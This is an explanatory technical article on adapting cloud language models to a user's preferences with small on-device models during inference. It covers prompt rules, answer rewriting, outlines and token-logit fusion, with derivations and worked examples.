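# Adapting cloud language models to user preferences with small on-device models during inference

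## Two models, one answer: the setting and its basic concepts

A large language model can fit its answers to one person without retraining if a much smaller model helps shape the text during generation. The large model (the cloud model) runs on a provider's servers. The small one (the device model) runs on the user's own phone or computer, where it has access to the user's profile, history and stated preferences (the personal context). Inference means running a trained model. Unlike training, it does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

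Suppose a user asks her phone to suggest something for dinner tonight. Her profile and three years of takeaway orders, both stored only on the phone, show that she eats no meat. The cloud model receives only the request and returns a good roast chicken recipe with sensible timings and a shopping list. The device model has her profile in its input, so it is unlikely to suggest chicken, but a model of its size tends to write a weaker recipe, perhaps one that omits the oven temperature or uses lentils missing from the ingredient list.

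She could send the word "vegetarian" with the request, and that would be enough for this one dinner. Sending preferences this way works less well as a general policy, because the evidence of what a person wants is often scattered across many messages, orders and old drafts. She may also not want some of it, such as a diagnosis or a religious diet, on a provider's server.

The device model is small because phones have limited memory. *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (Niu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory of typical smartphones at 6 to 12 gigabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes for a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor that providers use in large clusters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters (a "32B" model) needs 64 gigabytes for its parameters alone. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs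 16 gigabytes, more than these phones have. Meta's Llama 3.2 family therefore includes 1B and 3B text models for devices, while cloud models can have trillions of parameters.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes the request and the prefix, which is the part of the answer that already exists, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

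$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}$$

These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from it, either the most probable one or a random draw, adds the token to the prefix and runs the model again. Changing the distribution before a pick can therefore also change every later step.

In an invented example, the prefix is "Tonight you could make a" and only three continuations matter: chicken, mushroom and lentil, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Shifting these probabilities towards the vegetarian's preferences requires some measure of what she likes. A reward model provides this by scoring how well text fits a preference. Some reward models score only complete answers, while others can score a half-written answer or a single next token. In this example, the reward is −2 for chicken and +1 for each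 of the other two.

Chasing reward alone would be a mistake. The generator would always pick the highest-scoring token, whether or not it made sense after the prefix, and the cloud model's skill at writing would go to waste. Most methods therefore limit how far the new distribution $\pi$ may move from the original $P$, and they measure the distance with the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{P(a)}$$

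It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as $\pi$ puts weight on tokens that $P$ made improbable. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSteer*, state the aim of personalised generation as a trade between the two quantities: find the $\pi$ that maximises expected reward minus KL divergence. With a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, the problem has an exact solution:

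$$\pi^*(a) \propto P(a)\,\exp(r(a))$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best compromise adds each token's reward to its logit. In the dinner case, the logits become 0, 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.09 for chicken, 0.67 for mushroom and 0.24 for lentil. Expected reward and KL divergence are then both 0.73, so the net value is zero. Leaving the distribution unchanged would give a net value of −1.00. Putting all the probability on mushroom would give the full reward of 1 but a divergence of 1.41, for a net value of −0.41. Chicken keeps some probability even at the optimum, so a penalty of −2 can express a dislike, but a strict prohibition would need a far larger penalty.

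### Whose preferences

"Alignment" here means fitting a model's answers to one user's preferences. The word more often refers to the general training that a provider gives its model to make it helpful, honest and harmless, using judgements pooled from many people. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the target of that general training as a social preference, the mean of all individual preferences over answers. If nine users in ten eat meat, a model trained this way will lean towards suggesting chicken, even when the training has worked as intended.

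Personal alignment makes the reward depend on the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward $r(x, y, u)$ for request $x$, answer $y$ and user $u$, and looks for a separate best policy for each $u$. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, in practice a next-token distribution for every prefix. In a simple version of such a reward, Guan and colleagues give the user a stance between −1 and 1 on each of several qualities, such as technical detail or brevity, multiply each stance by the answer's rating on that quality, and add up the products. They note that most existing work treats the stances as fixed, even though the same person may want a clipped, professional reply to a technical question and a warm one in casual talk.

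In Guan and colleagues' scheme, general values set the limits within which personal preferences apply, so a user who loves foraged mushrooms should still get the warning about poisonous ones. In the two-model setting, the provider has normally done the general alignment in advance, and the device model adds only the personal part.

### What the two models can exchange

The cloud model and the personal context are on different machines, so the device model can influence the answer only through what those machines send each other. There are four main possibilities.

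The models can exchange text. The device model might write an instruction to go with the request ("no meat, under thirty minutes"), or rewrite the cloud model's finished recipe. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes some device models that act as gatekeepers, stripping or rephrasing personal details before a request leaves the device, and others that keep the whole personal context on the device and merge it with a general answer from the cloud. The provider only has to accept and return ordinary text. Lv and colleagues object that compressing what the user wants into a short prompt loses the finer points.

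Alternatively, the cloud model can send several complete candidate answers, and a reward model on the device can pick the one that suits the user best. Researchers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates. The cloud model needs no information about the user, but the device can only choose among the candidates it receives. If one dinner suggestion in ten is meatless, eight independent candidates will all contain meat about 43 per cent of the time.

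Token probabilities allow much finer control, because the software combines the two models' distributions at every step and picks the next token from the result. The combining can happen on the device, which then sends the cloud only the chosen tokens (device-side fusion), or on the server, which then receives the device model's probabilities (cloud-side fusion). *CoSteer* (2026) describes a device-side method that runs the device model with and without the personal context and uses the difference to adjust the cloud model's scores. The plain form of device-side fusion requires the provider to expose its model's scores, and it takes one round trip between phone and server per token, or 300 for a 300-token recipe.

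Drafting several tokens at a time reduces the traffic between the device and the cloud. The device model writes a short run of tokens, and the cloud model checks the whole run in one pass, keeping what passes and replacing the first token that fails. This is speculative decoding, originally developed to make large models faster. It suits personalisation because the drafts come from the model that has the personal context, but the standard check may reject personalised tokens because the cloud model lacks that context. Lv and colleagues give the example of a restaurant name, "Gino's", that is reasonable given the user's history but very improbable without it. Their method changes the test to allow for this.

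### How the literature divides the field

The *CoSteer* paper divides earlier work on joint generation into two approaches. In assistive alignment, developers train a small local model to help the large one fit the user's preferences during inference. In reward-guided decoding, a lightweight reward model supplies the preference signal. This division is a useful starting point, but it comes from one paper's short review of related work, and CoSteer itself does not fit neatly into either approach because it involves no training and no separate reward model.

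Surveys from 2025 divide the field in other ways, and they classify proxy-tuning differently. This method computes the difference between a small model's logits before and after fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and adds it to a large model's logits. It counts as assistive alignment by the definition in *CoSteer*. Xie and colleagues sort inference-time methods into prompting, reward- or value-guided decoding, and "logit rectification". They put proxy-tuning in the last group, along with Aligner, a small model that learns to correct another model's answers. Wang and colleagues sort by goal (performance, cost, privacy, trustworthiness) and place proxy-tuning under fine-tuning within the privacy category, although the large model's parameters never change and the adjustment takes place during inference.

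Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs*, instead classify collaboration by how the two models share the work. In the simplest category, task assignment, one model handles the whole request. This saves money on easy questions, but the vegetarian still gets either the chicken or the thin recipe. They also distinguish splitting a task into parts from mixing the models' work, at the level of whole tasks or of single tokens, as in speculative decoding. Niu and colleagues classify collaboration algorithms by whether they use data, features or parameters.

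These schemes are all valid, but most group together methods with very different practical demands. A method that exchanges text and one that exchanges probabilities may share a goal and a training recipe, yet differ in what the provider must offer, how often the phone must contact the server and what the provider can learn about the user. These differences depend mostly on the kind of message the phone and server exchange.

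### Could the small model manage alone?

Combining the two models is worthwhile only if a device model with the full personal context still falls short. Lv and colleagues tested this in a pilot study that compared Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-32B, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-32B, on six writing tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two benchmarks built from real users' texts. The tasks were to write news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, paraphrased tweets, abstracts, product reviews and longer posts on a topic. The 32B models received no personal context. The small models were personalized in four ways: retrieval, which puts relevant pieces of the user's history into the prompt; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters; the two together; and fine-tuning on examples that already contain retrieved material. The researchers scored each output against a reference text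 using ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which count overlapping words and word sequences.

The 32B model beat every version of the small model it was paired with in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered two model pairs, six tasks and two scores. Both exceptions were on ROUGE-L, for topic writing with the 0.6B model and for paper titles with the 1.5B model. The margins varied widely. On reviews, Qwen3-32B scored 31.18 on ROUGE-1 against 24.42 for the best 0.6B version, while on abstracts the scores were 40.18 and 39.98. Personalizing the small model also had inconsistent effects, and LoRA cut the 0.6B model's ROUGE-1 on topic writing from 26.32 to 14.20. The study used the 100 most active users, whose long histories give retrieval and fine-tuning plenty of data, so users with shorter histories would probably benefit even less.

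The pilot supports combining models, though less broadly than the paper concludes. It also included tasks where the answer is a label or a rating, and the small models often did best on these. When choosing a tag for a film, the 0.6B model with LoRA was right 85 per cent of the time and the 32B model 16 per cent. Knowledge of the user's habits matters more when the answer is a single word. Word overlap is also a poor measure for the dinner problem, because a fluent chicken recipe can share most of its words with a vegetarian one.

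Size is the larger reservation. The small models had 0.6B and 1.5B parameters, and in the same paper an 8B model with retrieval beats the 32B model without context on five of six scores. The experiments in *CoSteer*, a paper from the same research group, show where the balance tips. On CoGenesis, a benchmark of personalised writing, GPT-4o graded the answers of three Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Without personal context | With personal context |
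|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.63 | 7.81 |
| 7B | 8.00 | 8.62 |
| 32B | 8.12 | 8.83 |

A 32B model without context scores between a 1.5B model and a 7B model with context. How large the small model must be to match the 32B model also depends on the task. On abstracts, even Qwen3-0.6B with context scored higher in *CoSteer*'s experiments than Qwen3-32B without it (42.48 against 41.05 on ROUGE-1), the reverse of the pilot's narrow result. *CoSteer* used a stronger retriever and the full test sets, but Lv and colleagues found that a better retriever alone did not reverse the order, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

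The case for using a cloud model is therefore strong for most kinds of writing on a phone limited to a model of about 1B parameters. It is weaker on a laptop that can run a 7B or 8B model. On CoGenesis, the device model with context already comes within 0.21 points of the 32B model with context, so combining the two could add little. However, 32B is modest by cloud standards, and the device model would probably trail the far larger models that providers can run by a wider margin.

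## Exchanging text: the small model writes instructions or corrects the answer

Methods that exchange only text work with any cloud model, even if the provider keeps the model's logits and parameters secret. The device model can add instructions to the request or change the answer after it arrives.

### Adding rules to the request

Any small chat model can try to write an instruction like the vegetarian's "no meat, under thirty minutes". Writing a good one is harder, because the model has to pick the few details that matter for the request and predict what the cloud model would get wrong without them. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this, which they called preference agents.

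Training starts from texts that the user has already written. Each example pairs an input $x$, which is a short statement of what she wanted to write plus some data about the task, with the text $g$ that she actually wrote. The large model $M_L$ first answers $x$ without any information about her, which gives a generic text $y_z$. It then compares $y_z$ with $g$ and describes the difference as a list of rules $p$ in plain language. Finally, fine-tuning teaches the small model $M_S$ to produce $p$ from $x$ alone, which makes it the agent $M_A$:

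$$y_z = M_L(x), \qquad p = M_L(y_z, g), \qquad M_S \xrightarrow{\;(x,\,p)\;} M_A$$

For a new request, the agent writes the rules and the large model answers with both in its prompt:

$$p = M_A(x), \qquad y_a = M_L(x, p)$$

Suppose a manager wants to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved to Friday. The generic draft is two paragraphs long and includes "I hope you are well", while the manager's real email was one line with no greeting. The rules would be something like "one sentence, no greeting, no sign-off", and the agent learns to predict them for messages of this kind.

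Shashidhar and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the small model and kept training within 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, which suits a good desktop computer better than a phone. The large models were Llama-3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test data were emails by 15 Enron employees, Amazon reviews by 15 customers, and *New Yorker* articles by 401 writers. Because the articles had so many writers, they tested the magazine's house style rather than one person's style.

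GPT-4o compared pairs of outputs and chose the one closer to the real text. Across all the datasets, the agent's version beat the large model without rules in 74.1 per cent of comparisons. Human judges preferred the agent's version in 84.5 per cent of cases. Its advantage was largest on emails, where it won 83.7 to 88.2 per cent of comparisons depending on the large model, and smaller on reviews (63.8 to 69.5 per cent). In another test with five email senders, each agent generally did best on the sender whose emails it had learned from, so the agents had learned more than how to write emails in general.

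A simpler alternative, which needs no training, is to put a few example texts in the large model's prompt. The agent beat this alternative in 62.0 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 73.4 per cent of those judged by people. The experiments also cast some doubt on the method's central step, in which the large model compares the user's text with a generic draft to write rules. When the large model wrote rules from the user's text alone, the resulting agent did almost as well, and people preferred the full method only 52.0 per cent of the time.

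Training also creates a privacy problem, because the large model has to read $g$, the user's own writing, to derive the rules. If that model is Claude or Gemini, the provider receives her old emails before the agent exists. She could use an open model instead, but a 70B model will not fit on her device.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains the small model, called the advisor, with reinforcement learning instead of using example texts. The advisor proposes several pieces of advice for a request, the large model answers once with each, and a program scores the answers. Training then makes the advice that led to higher scores more likely. One task was to write reviews for five named users, each with a hidden preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words. Another gave each user a preferred reading level, and a third asked for worked maths solutions for students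 who liked or disliked certain teaching methods. With a 7B advisor, GPT-4o mini scored between 0.94 and 0.996 out of 1 on the three tasks. Without further training, the same advisors raised GPT-5 to between 85 and 100 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for methods that search for one fixed prompt.

This transfer matters because Shashidhar and colleagues had found that how well rules work can depend on the model reading them. Llama-3-70B followed rules from Llama models better than rules from GPT-4, and rules written by human experts did 16.8 per cent worse than model-written ones. If advice carries over between cloud models, a user does not have to retrain her device model whenever the provider releases a new one. With GPT-5, however, some of the advantage disappeared for review length and maths solutions.

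The advisor results don't yet show that a phone could learn its owner's preferences in practice. The researchers trained on eight H100 processors, and they estimate that training on 200 examples would take 32,000 calls to the large model (20 passes, with 8 pieces of advice per example in each pass), which is more answers than any user would rate. They could score answers automatically because the preferences were simulated and simple. The advisor's starting prompt also contained hints such as "consider the length of the review". With the hint, the advisor reached a reward of 0.941 after five passes. Without it, the reward was 0.749 after five passes and took up to 20 passes to catch up.

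The advisors outperformed a prompt that listed every user's preferences, but GPT-4o mini had to find the right user in that list. A fairer baseline would be a prompt with only the current user's preference, such as "write about 300 words", which may be enough when the preference fits in a sentence. The main experiments did not include this baseline.

### Rewriting the cloud model's answer

Rules tell the provider something about the user. To avoid this, the device can send the plain request and correct the answer locally.

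Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to make corrections, though for a different purpose. An Aligner takes the request $x$ and the large model's answer $y_o$ and writes a corrected answer $y_c$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

where $\mu_\phi$ is the small model with parameters $\phi$. In other words, training makes the correction as probable as possible given the request and the first answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning with a draft added to the input, and it requires no access to the large model's parameters. The reasoning behind it is that correcting an answer takes less ability than writing one, since the small model can copy whatever is already good. Ji and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up stage in which the right output was simply the original answer, and only then trained on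 corrections.

The training set had about 50,000 examples. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revised answers from various open models to make the answers more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers attached Aligners with 2B, 7B and 13B parameters to 11 other models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each corrected answer with the original, and the score was the percentage of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost.

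The paper's headline figure for the 7B version is an average helpfulness gain of 68.9 per cent across two datasets, replies to emotional messages (82.5 per cent) and summaries of dialogues (55.2 per cent). On two sets of safety questions, helpfulness rose by only 21.9 per cent and harmlessness by 23.8 per cent. The gain on a test of truthfulness was 4.0 per cent. Gains also tended to be smaller when the original model was strong. Correcting GPT-4's answers improved them by 27.7 per cent on emotional messages and 6.2 per cent on summaries, but lowered truthfulness by 1.2 per cent. The much weaker Alpaca-7B gained 99.4 per cent on emotional messages. A small model on a phone that corrects a strong cloud model's answers is closer to the GPT-4 case.

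All of these tests measured general helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, not a particular user's taste. Even for the emotional messages, the judges applied the same standard to everyone, although some people want sympathy after a bad day and others want to hear about something else.

Training a personal Aligner would require cloud answers paired with the versions the user would have preferred. A user might produce a few hundred pairs by editing answers over a year, far short of 50,000. Shashidhar and colleagues also object that matching a person's style may mean rewriting a whole email, and that a small model may lose the large model's knowledge and coherence in the process. They did not test an Aligner. Their nearest evidence is an 8B model they fine-tuned to write the user's texts directly, which lost to the preference agent in 92.2 per cent of human comparisons. Annotators said it often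 made up important information. However, that model had no cloud draft to copy facts from, so an Aligner could do better.

*Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects the answer sentence by sentence as the large model produces it. The small model copies each good sentence and rewrites the others. An early correction can then steer the rest of the answer, which leaves less to repair. For example, if the small model changes "chicken" to "mushrooms" in the first sentence of the recipe, the cloud model will go on to write about mushrooms. But between a phone and a server, this would take a round trip for every sentence. The corrected sentences would also reveal the user's preferences to the provider, which would remove most of the privacy advantage of rewriting.

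### Filling in a generic outline

The device model can also take over earlier, when the cloud model has produced only a plan. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CoGenesis*, split a writing task into a general instruction $t$, such as "write a speech for a charity dinner", and a private part that stays on the device with the rest of the personal context $C$. The cloud model receives only $t$ and returns an outline:

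$$r_{\text{sketch}} = \mathrm{Decoding}_{\text{LLM}}(t;\theta_l)$$

The prompt asks for 8 to 15 points of three to five words each, for example "host's welcoming toast". The device model then writes the full text from the instruction, the context and the outline:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r P(r \mid t, C, r_{\text{sketch}};\theta_s)$$

Here $\theta_l$ and $\theta_s$ are the parameters of the large and the small model. Only the small model needs fine-tuning.

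For training and testing, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent about 1,700 users with profiles, activity logs and writing samples. They also used real emails and abstracts of scholarly papers. GPT-4-turbo graded the results. The best small model, StableLM-Zephyr with 1.6B parameters, received these overall scores:

| | Invented users | Emails | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo without context | 6.10 | 5.10 | 8.42 |
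| Fine-tuned 1.6B model with context | 8.30 | 7.58 | 7.96 |
| The same 1.6B model with GPT-4-turbo's outline | 8.48 | 7.68 | 8.28 |
| GPT-4-turbo with context | 8.85 | 8.31 | 8.64 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The 1.6B model scored 6.88 on the invented users before fine-tuning, which added 1.42 points, and the outline added another 0.18. On abstracts, the combination scored lower than the cloud model, GPT-4-turbo, did on its own without any context.

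The outline did little for personalisation, which the judge graded separately. For the same 1.6B model, the personalisation score stayed at 8.56 on the invented users and fell slightly on emails and abstracts. For other small models, the score rose in some cases and fell in others, and TinyLlama lost 0.52 points on the invented users. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to the outline coming from a model without context. A generic outline can commit the text to points that the user would never make.

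Human judges compared the outline method with the fine-tuned small model alone, this time for Qwen models of 72B and 1.8B parameters. Of 50 comparisons, the outline method won 27, lost 20 and tied 3, a margin that could easily be due to chance. A second version of CoGenesis, which combines token probabilities, won 32 and lost 13.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the small models the large model's complete answer instead of the outline. The small models then generally scored even lower than they did with no help. This suggests that models of this size might do poorly at rewriting on a phone, where they would have to work from a full answer, although the models tested had not been trained to correct answers as Aligner is.

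### What a conversation between the models loses

Rules and outlines travel in one direction. If the cloud model can ask questions, it can request the private information it needs, and the device model does not have to guess what is relevant. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, measured how well this works in a protocol called Minion. A small local model reads a long document, GPT-4o receives only a question about it, and the two chat until GPT-4o gives an answer. The questions concerned company financial reports (FinanceBench), patient records (LongHealth) and scientific papers (QASPER). The table gives the share of correct answers with an 8B Llama model as the local one, and the provider's average charge per question:

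| | FinanceBench | LongHealth | QASPER | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the document | 0.826 | 0.748 | 0.598 | 0.724 | $0.233 |
| Local 8B model alone | 0.326 | 0.468 | 0.538 | 0.444 | $0 |
| Minion | 0.804 | 0.635 | 0.450 | 0.630 | $0.008 |
| MinionS | 0.804 | 0.740 | 0.582 | 0.709 | $0.042 |

The Minion chat cut cloud costs by a factor of about 30 and kept 87 per cent of GPT-4o's accuracy (0.630 compared with 0.724). It closed about 66 per cent of the accuracy gap between the local and cloud models, since the local model alone got 44 per cent of the questions right. The paper at one point mistakenly gives 87 per cent as the share of the gap closed. On scientific papers, the chat did worse than the local model alone.

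Narayan and colleagues traced the losses to two weaknesses of small models. Their accuracy on a simple search task fell by 13 per cent as the text grew from under 1,000 to over 65,000 tokens. Small models also did badly on instructions with several parts, and splitting these instructions into separate requests improved performance by 56 percentage points.

The second protocol, MinionS, works around both problems. GPT-4o writes a short program that runs on the user's computer and cuts the document into pieces, each with one simple instruction. The local model works through the pieces in parallel and discards those with nothing relevant. GPT-4o then combines the remaining results or asks for another round. MinionS kept 97.9 per cent of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. Much of the loss in the plain chat therefore came from how the models divided the work, and text itself was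 less of an obstacle than the first result suggests.

These tasks were questions about documents, each with one correct answer, and did not involve preferences. GPT-4o could ask for "total revenue in 2015" because the question specified what to look for. When someone wants dinner, the cloud model has to work out for itself that it should ask about diet, budget and what is already in the fridge, and if it forgets one of these, its answer won't be obviously wrong. The 87 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how well personalisation by text would work. A device model that has to read three years of takeaway orders would still have the same weakness with long texts, and dividing the history into pieces might help there too.

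Model size is another obstacle on phones. *Minions*, a shorter account of the same work by Eyuboglu, Biderman and Narayan, reports that local models below 3B parameters were not effective in either protocol. The study also does not address privacy. The local model sends GPT-4o whatever it extracts from the document, which in the medical tests means details from patient records.

### Revealing a preference or accepting weaker prose

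A rule can reveal what the profile said and sometimes more. From "No pork, no wine in the sauce, ready just after sunset", the provider could probably guess the user's religion, even though the rule doesn't mention it. Few people would mind a provider learning that they like short emails without a greeting. But the preference agents mostly wrote rules of 100 to 150 tokens per request, and over many requests even bland rules may together reveal enough to make a user recognisable.

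When the device model rewrites an answer locally, the provider sees only the original request, but the prose is only as good as the device model can write. A small model can easily replace a placeholder with a friend's name. Turning a roast chicken recipe into a mushroom dish is harder, because the model must also change the cooking time and shopping list and remove the advice to check that the juices run clear. A 1B model may well miss one of these changes, whereas a cloud model given the rule "no meat" writes a mushroom recipe from the start. Rules are therefore better for preferences that change the substance of an answer, provided the user is willing to disclose them, while local rewriting suits private details that fit into an otherwise good text.

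CoGenesis and local rewriting assume that the request itself is safe to send, but real requests often mix the task with private facts in one sentence. *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts requests on the device. It looks for names, places and similar items, gives each type a sensitivity weight and adds up the weights to get a risk score. A small classifier then sends the request to the cloud model, keeps it on the device or has the two models collaborate. The system also checks for the words "I" and "my", so it protects "Tokyo" in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in a question about which country Tokyo is in.

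In collaboration, the device replaces the sensitive items at random before sending the request. The cloud model writes an outline for the altered request, and the device model completes it using the original. With $K$ possible values, the true one survives with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection. With 20 cities and $\varepsilon = 2$, the request still says Tokyo 28 per cent of the time. Otherwise the cloud model plans a trip to some other city, and the small model has to turn the outline back into a plan for Tokyo.

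PRISM applies this step to the type of each item and then to its value, dividing a fixed total $\varepsilon$ between them. For sensitive types such as names, its formula gives the type a larger $\varepsilon$, which keeps the type intact more often. The cloud model can therefore usually tell that the item is a name, but the name itself is close to random. This contradicts the description by Zhan and colleagues, who write that sensitive types are disguised more heavily at the level of type.

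Zhan and colleagues report that PRISM uses 40 to 50 per cent as much energy and time as methods that add noise less selectively. They tested it on synthetic requests about medicine, tourism, banking and general knowledge, so the results do not show whether the answers matched any user's preferences. The design also handles preferences poorly. "I can't stand chicken" contains no name or place and gets a risk score of zero, as do many other sentences that reveal a lot about their writers.

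## Adding a small model's preferences to the large model's token scores

The best-known rule for combining token probabilities uses three models: the cloud model, a small model fine-tuned on the user's texts or choices, and the same small model before fine-tuning. It multiplies the cloud model's probability for a token $a$ by the factor by which fine-tuning changed the small model's probability:

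$$p_{\text{fused}}(a) \propto p_{\text{cloud}}(a)\,\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(a)}{p_{\text{untuned}}(a)}$$

If fine-tuning on a vegetarian's orders made "steak" five times less likely for the small model, the rule divides the cloud model's probability for "steak" by five, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The rule follows from the trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence, with one added assumption.

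### Deriving the rule

For a cloud distribution $P$ and a reward $r(a)$, the best distribution $\pi$ maximises expected reward minus KL divergence, with a positive number $\beta$ now setting the price of divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{P(a)}$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

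$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{P(a)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ turns everything that does not depend on $a$ into a normalising constant $Z$:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(a)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_b P(b)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The vegetarian's dinner example uses this solution with $\beta = 1$. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so every other distribution gives a lower $J$.

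The formula needs a reward, and a phone rarely has one to hand. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, obtain one by running the formula backwards. Fine-tuning turns a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into a new model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$. Whatever the training method, one can treat $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ as the best compromise for some reward, and solving for that reward gives

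$$r(a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every token and disappears in the normalisation. This log-ratio is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Taking the log-ratio from the small pair and inserting it into the formula for the cloud model cancels $\beta$ and leaves the rule above. In terms of logits, the software adds the tuned small model's score to the cloud model's score and subtracts the untuned one's.

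Using a small model's reward for a large model assumes that the same fine-tuning would have multiplied the large model's probabilities by the same factors, apart from normalisation. The algebra is exact, but it does not prove this assumption, and only experiments can show how closely it holds.

Mitchell and colleagues derive the rule for complete answers. Normalising over every possible answer is infeasible, so they apply the rule one token at a time, which ignores how the answer is likely to continue. Suppose the small model gives "chicken" a low score, and the cloud model almost always follows "roast" with "chicken". The exact rule would lower the probability of "roast", because most answers that begin this way will score badly. The token-by-token version lowers only the probability of "chicken" after "roast" has been chosen, when few good continuations may remain.

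### A worked example

In an invented case, only three foods can come next:

| | Steak | Salad | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Untuned small model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tuned small model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tuned divided by untuned | 0.20 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| Cloud model times this ratio | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fused distribution | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Dividing the numbers in the fifth row by their total, 0.77, gives the last row. Salad ranks first even though tofu received the larger boost, because the cloud model gave tofu a low probability. The tuned small model alone would have chosen tofu.

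Dividing by the untuned model's probability removes the small model's general tendencies. Before fine-tuning, the small model already gave tofu twice the probability that the cloud model did. That difference has nothing to do with the user, so only the rise from 0.2 to 0.5 after fine-tuning should count.

An exponent $\alpha$ on the ratio controls how strong the adjustment is. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the fused probabilities are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and with $\alpha = 2$ they are 0.02, 0.45 and 0.53, which puts tofu first. Changing $\alpha$ has the same effect as applying a different divergence penalty to the cloud model than the one used to train the small model.

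### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Researchers added and subtracted the logits of several models before they used the technique for personalisation. DExperts (2021) steered a language model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert", and other researchers used similar arithmetic to make text less toxic or more positive.

Mitchell and colleagues arrived at the rule in October 2023 while studying which abilities a model gains from pretraining on a huge body of text and which it gains from later fine-tuning to follow instructions. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines pretraining at one model size with fine-tuning at another. For instance, they took the difference in token scores between the 7B chat and base versions of Llama 2 and added it to the 70B base model's scores, which they called up-scaling. They also did the reverse, adding the difference between a large pair's scores to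 those of a small base model.

The experiments used models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, tested on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum that explains difficult subjects simply. GPT-4 estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied with each answer, and checked the facts. On average, up-scaling captured nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy from the small chat model to the large one. It improved helpfulness less, and helpfulness depended more on the size of the models that supplied the fine-tuning.

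That division is a drawback when the small models run on a phone. The cloud model can contribute its knowledge, but the small pair supplies the change in behaviour, and small pairs improved helpfulness less than large ones did. However, these tests measured helpfulness to a general critical user, so a small model might do better at learning one person's taste. The factual scores also call for some caution, because in a separate check GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error only 61 per cent of the time. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent.

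Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned one 7B model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two log-ratios in different proportions while generating text. Changing the proportions moved the answers smoothly between the two aims without retraining. A user could perhaps balance brevity against detail in the same way.

The other experiment tested a filter for very rare tokens, whose ratios can be enormous. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, although both estimates may be little better than noise. The filter reset a related ratio, between the large and small base models, to 1 for tokens to which the tuned small model assigned a low probability. A mild version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, while two stricter versions increased them to about 0.35. The rule was therefore fairly robust without a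 filter, at least for these models.

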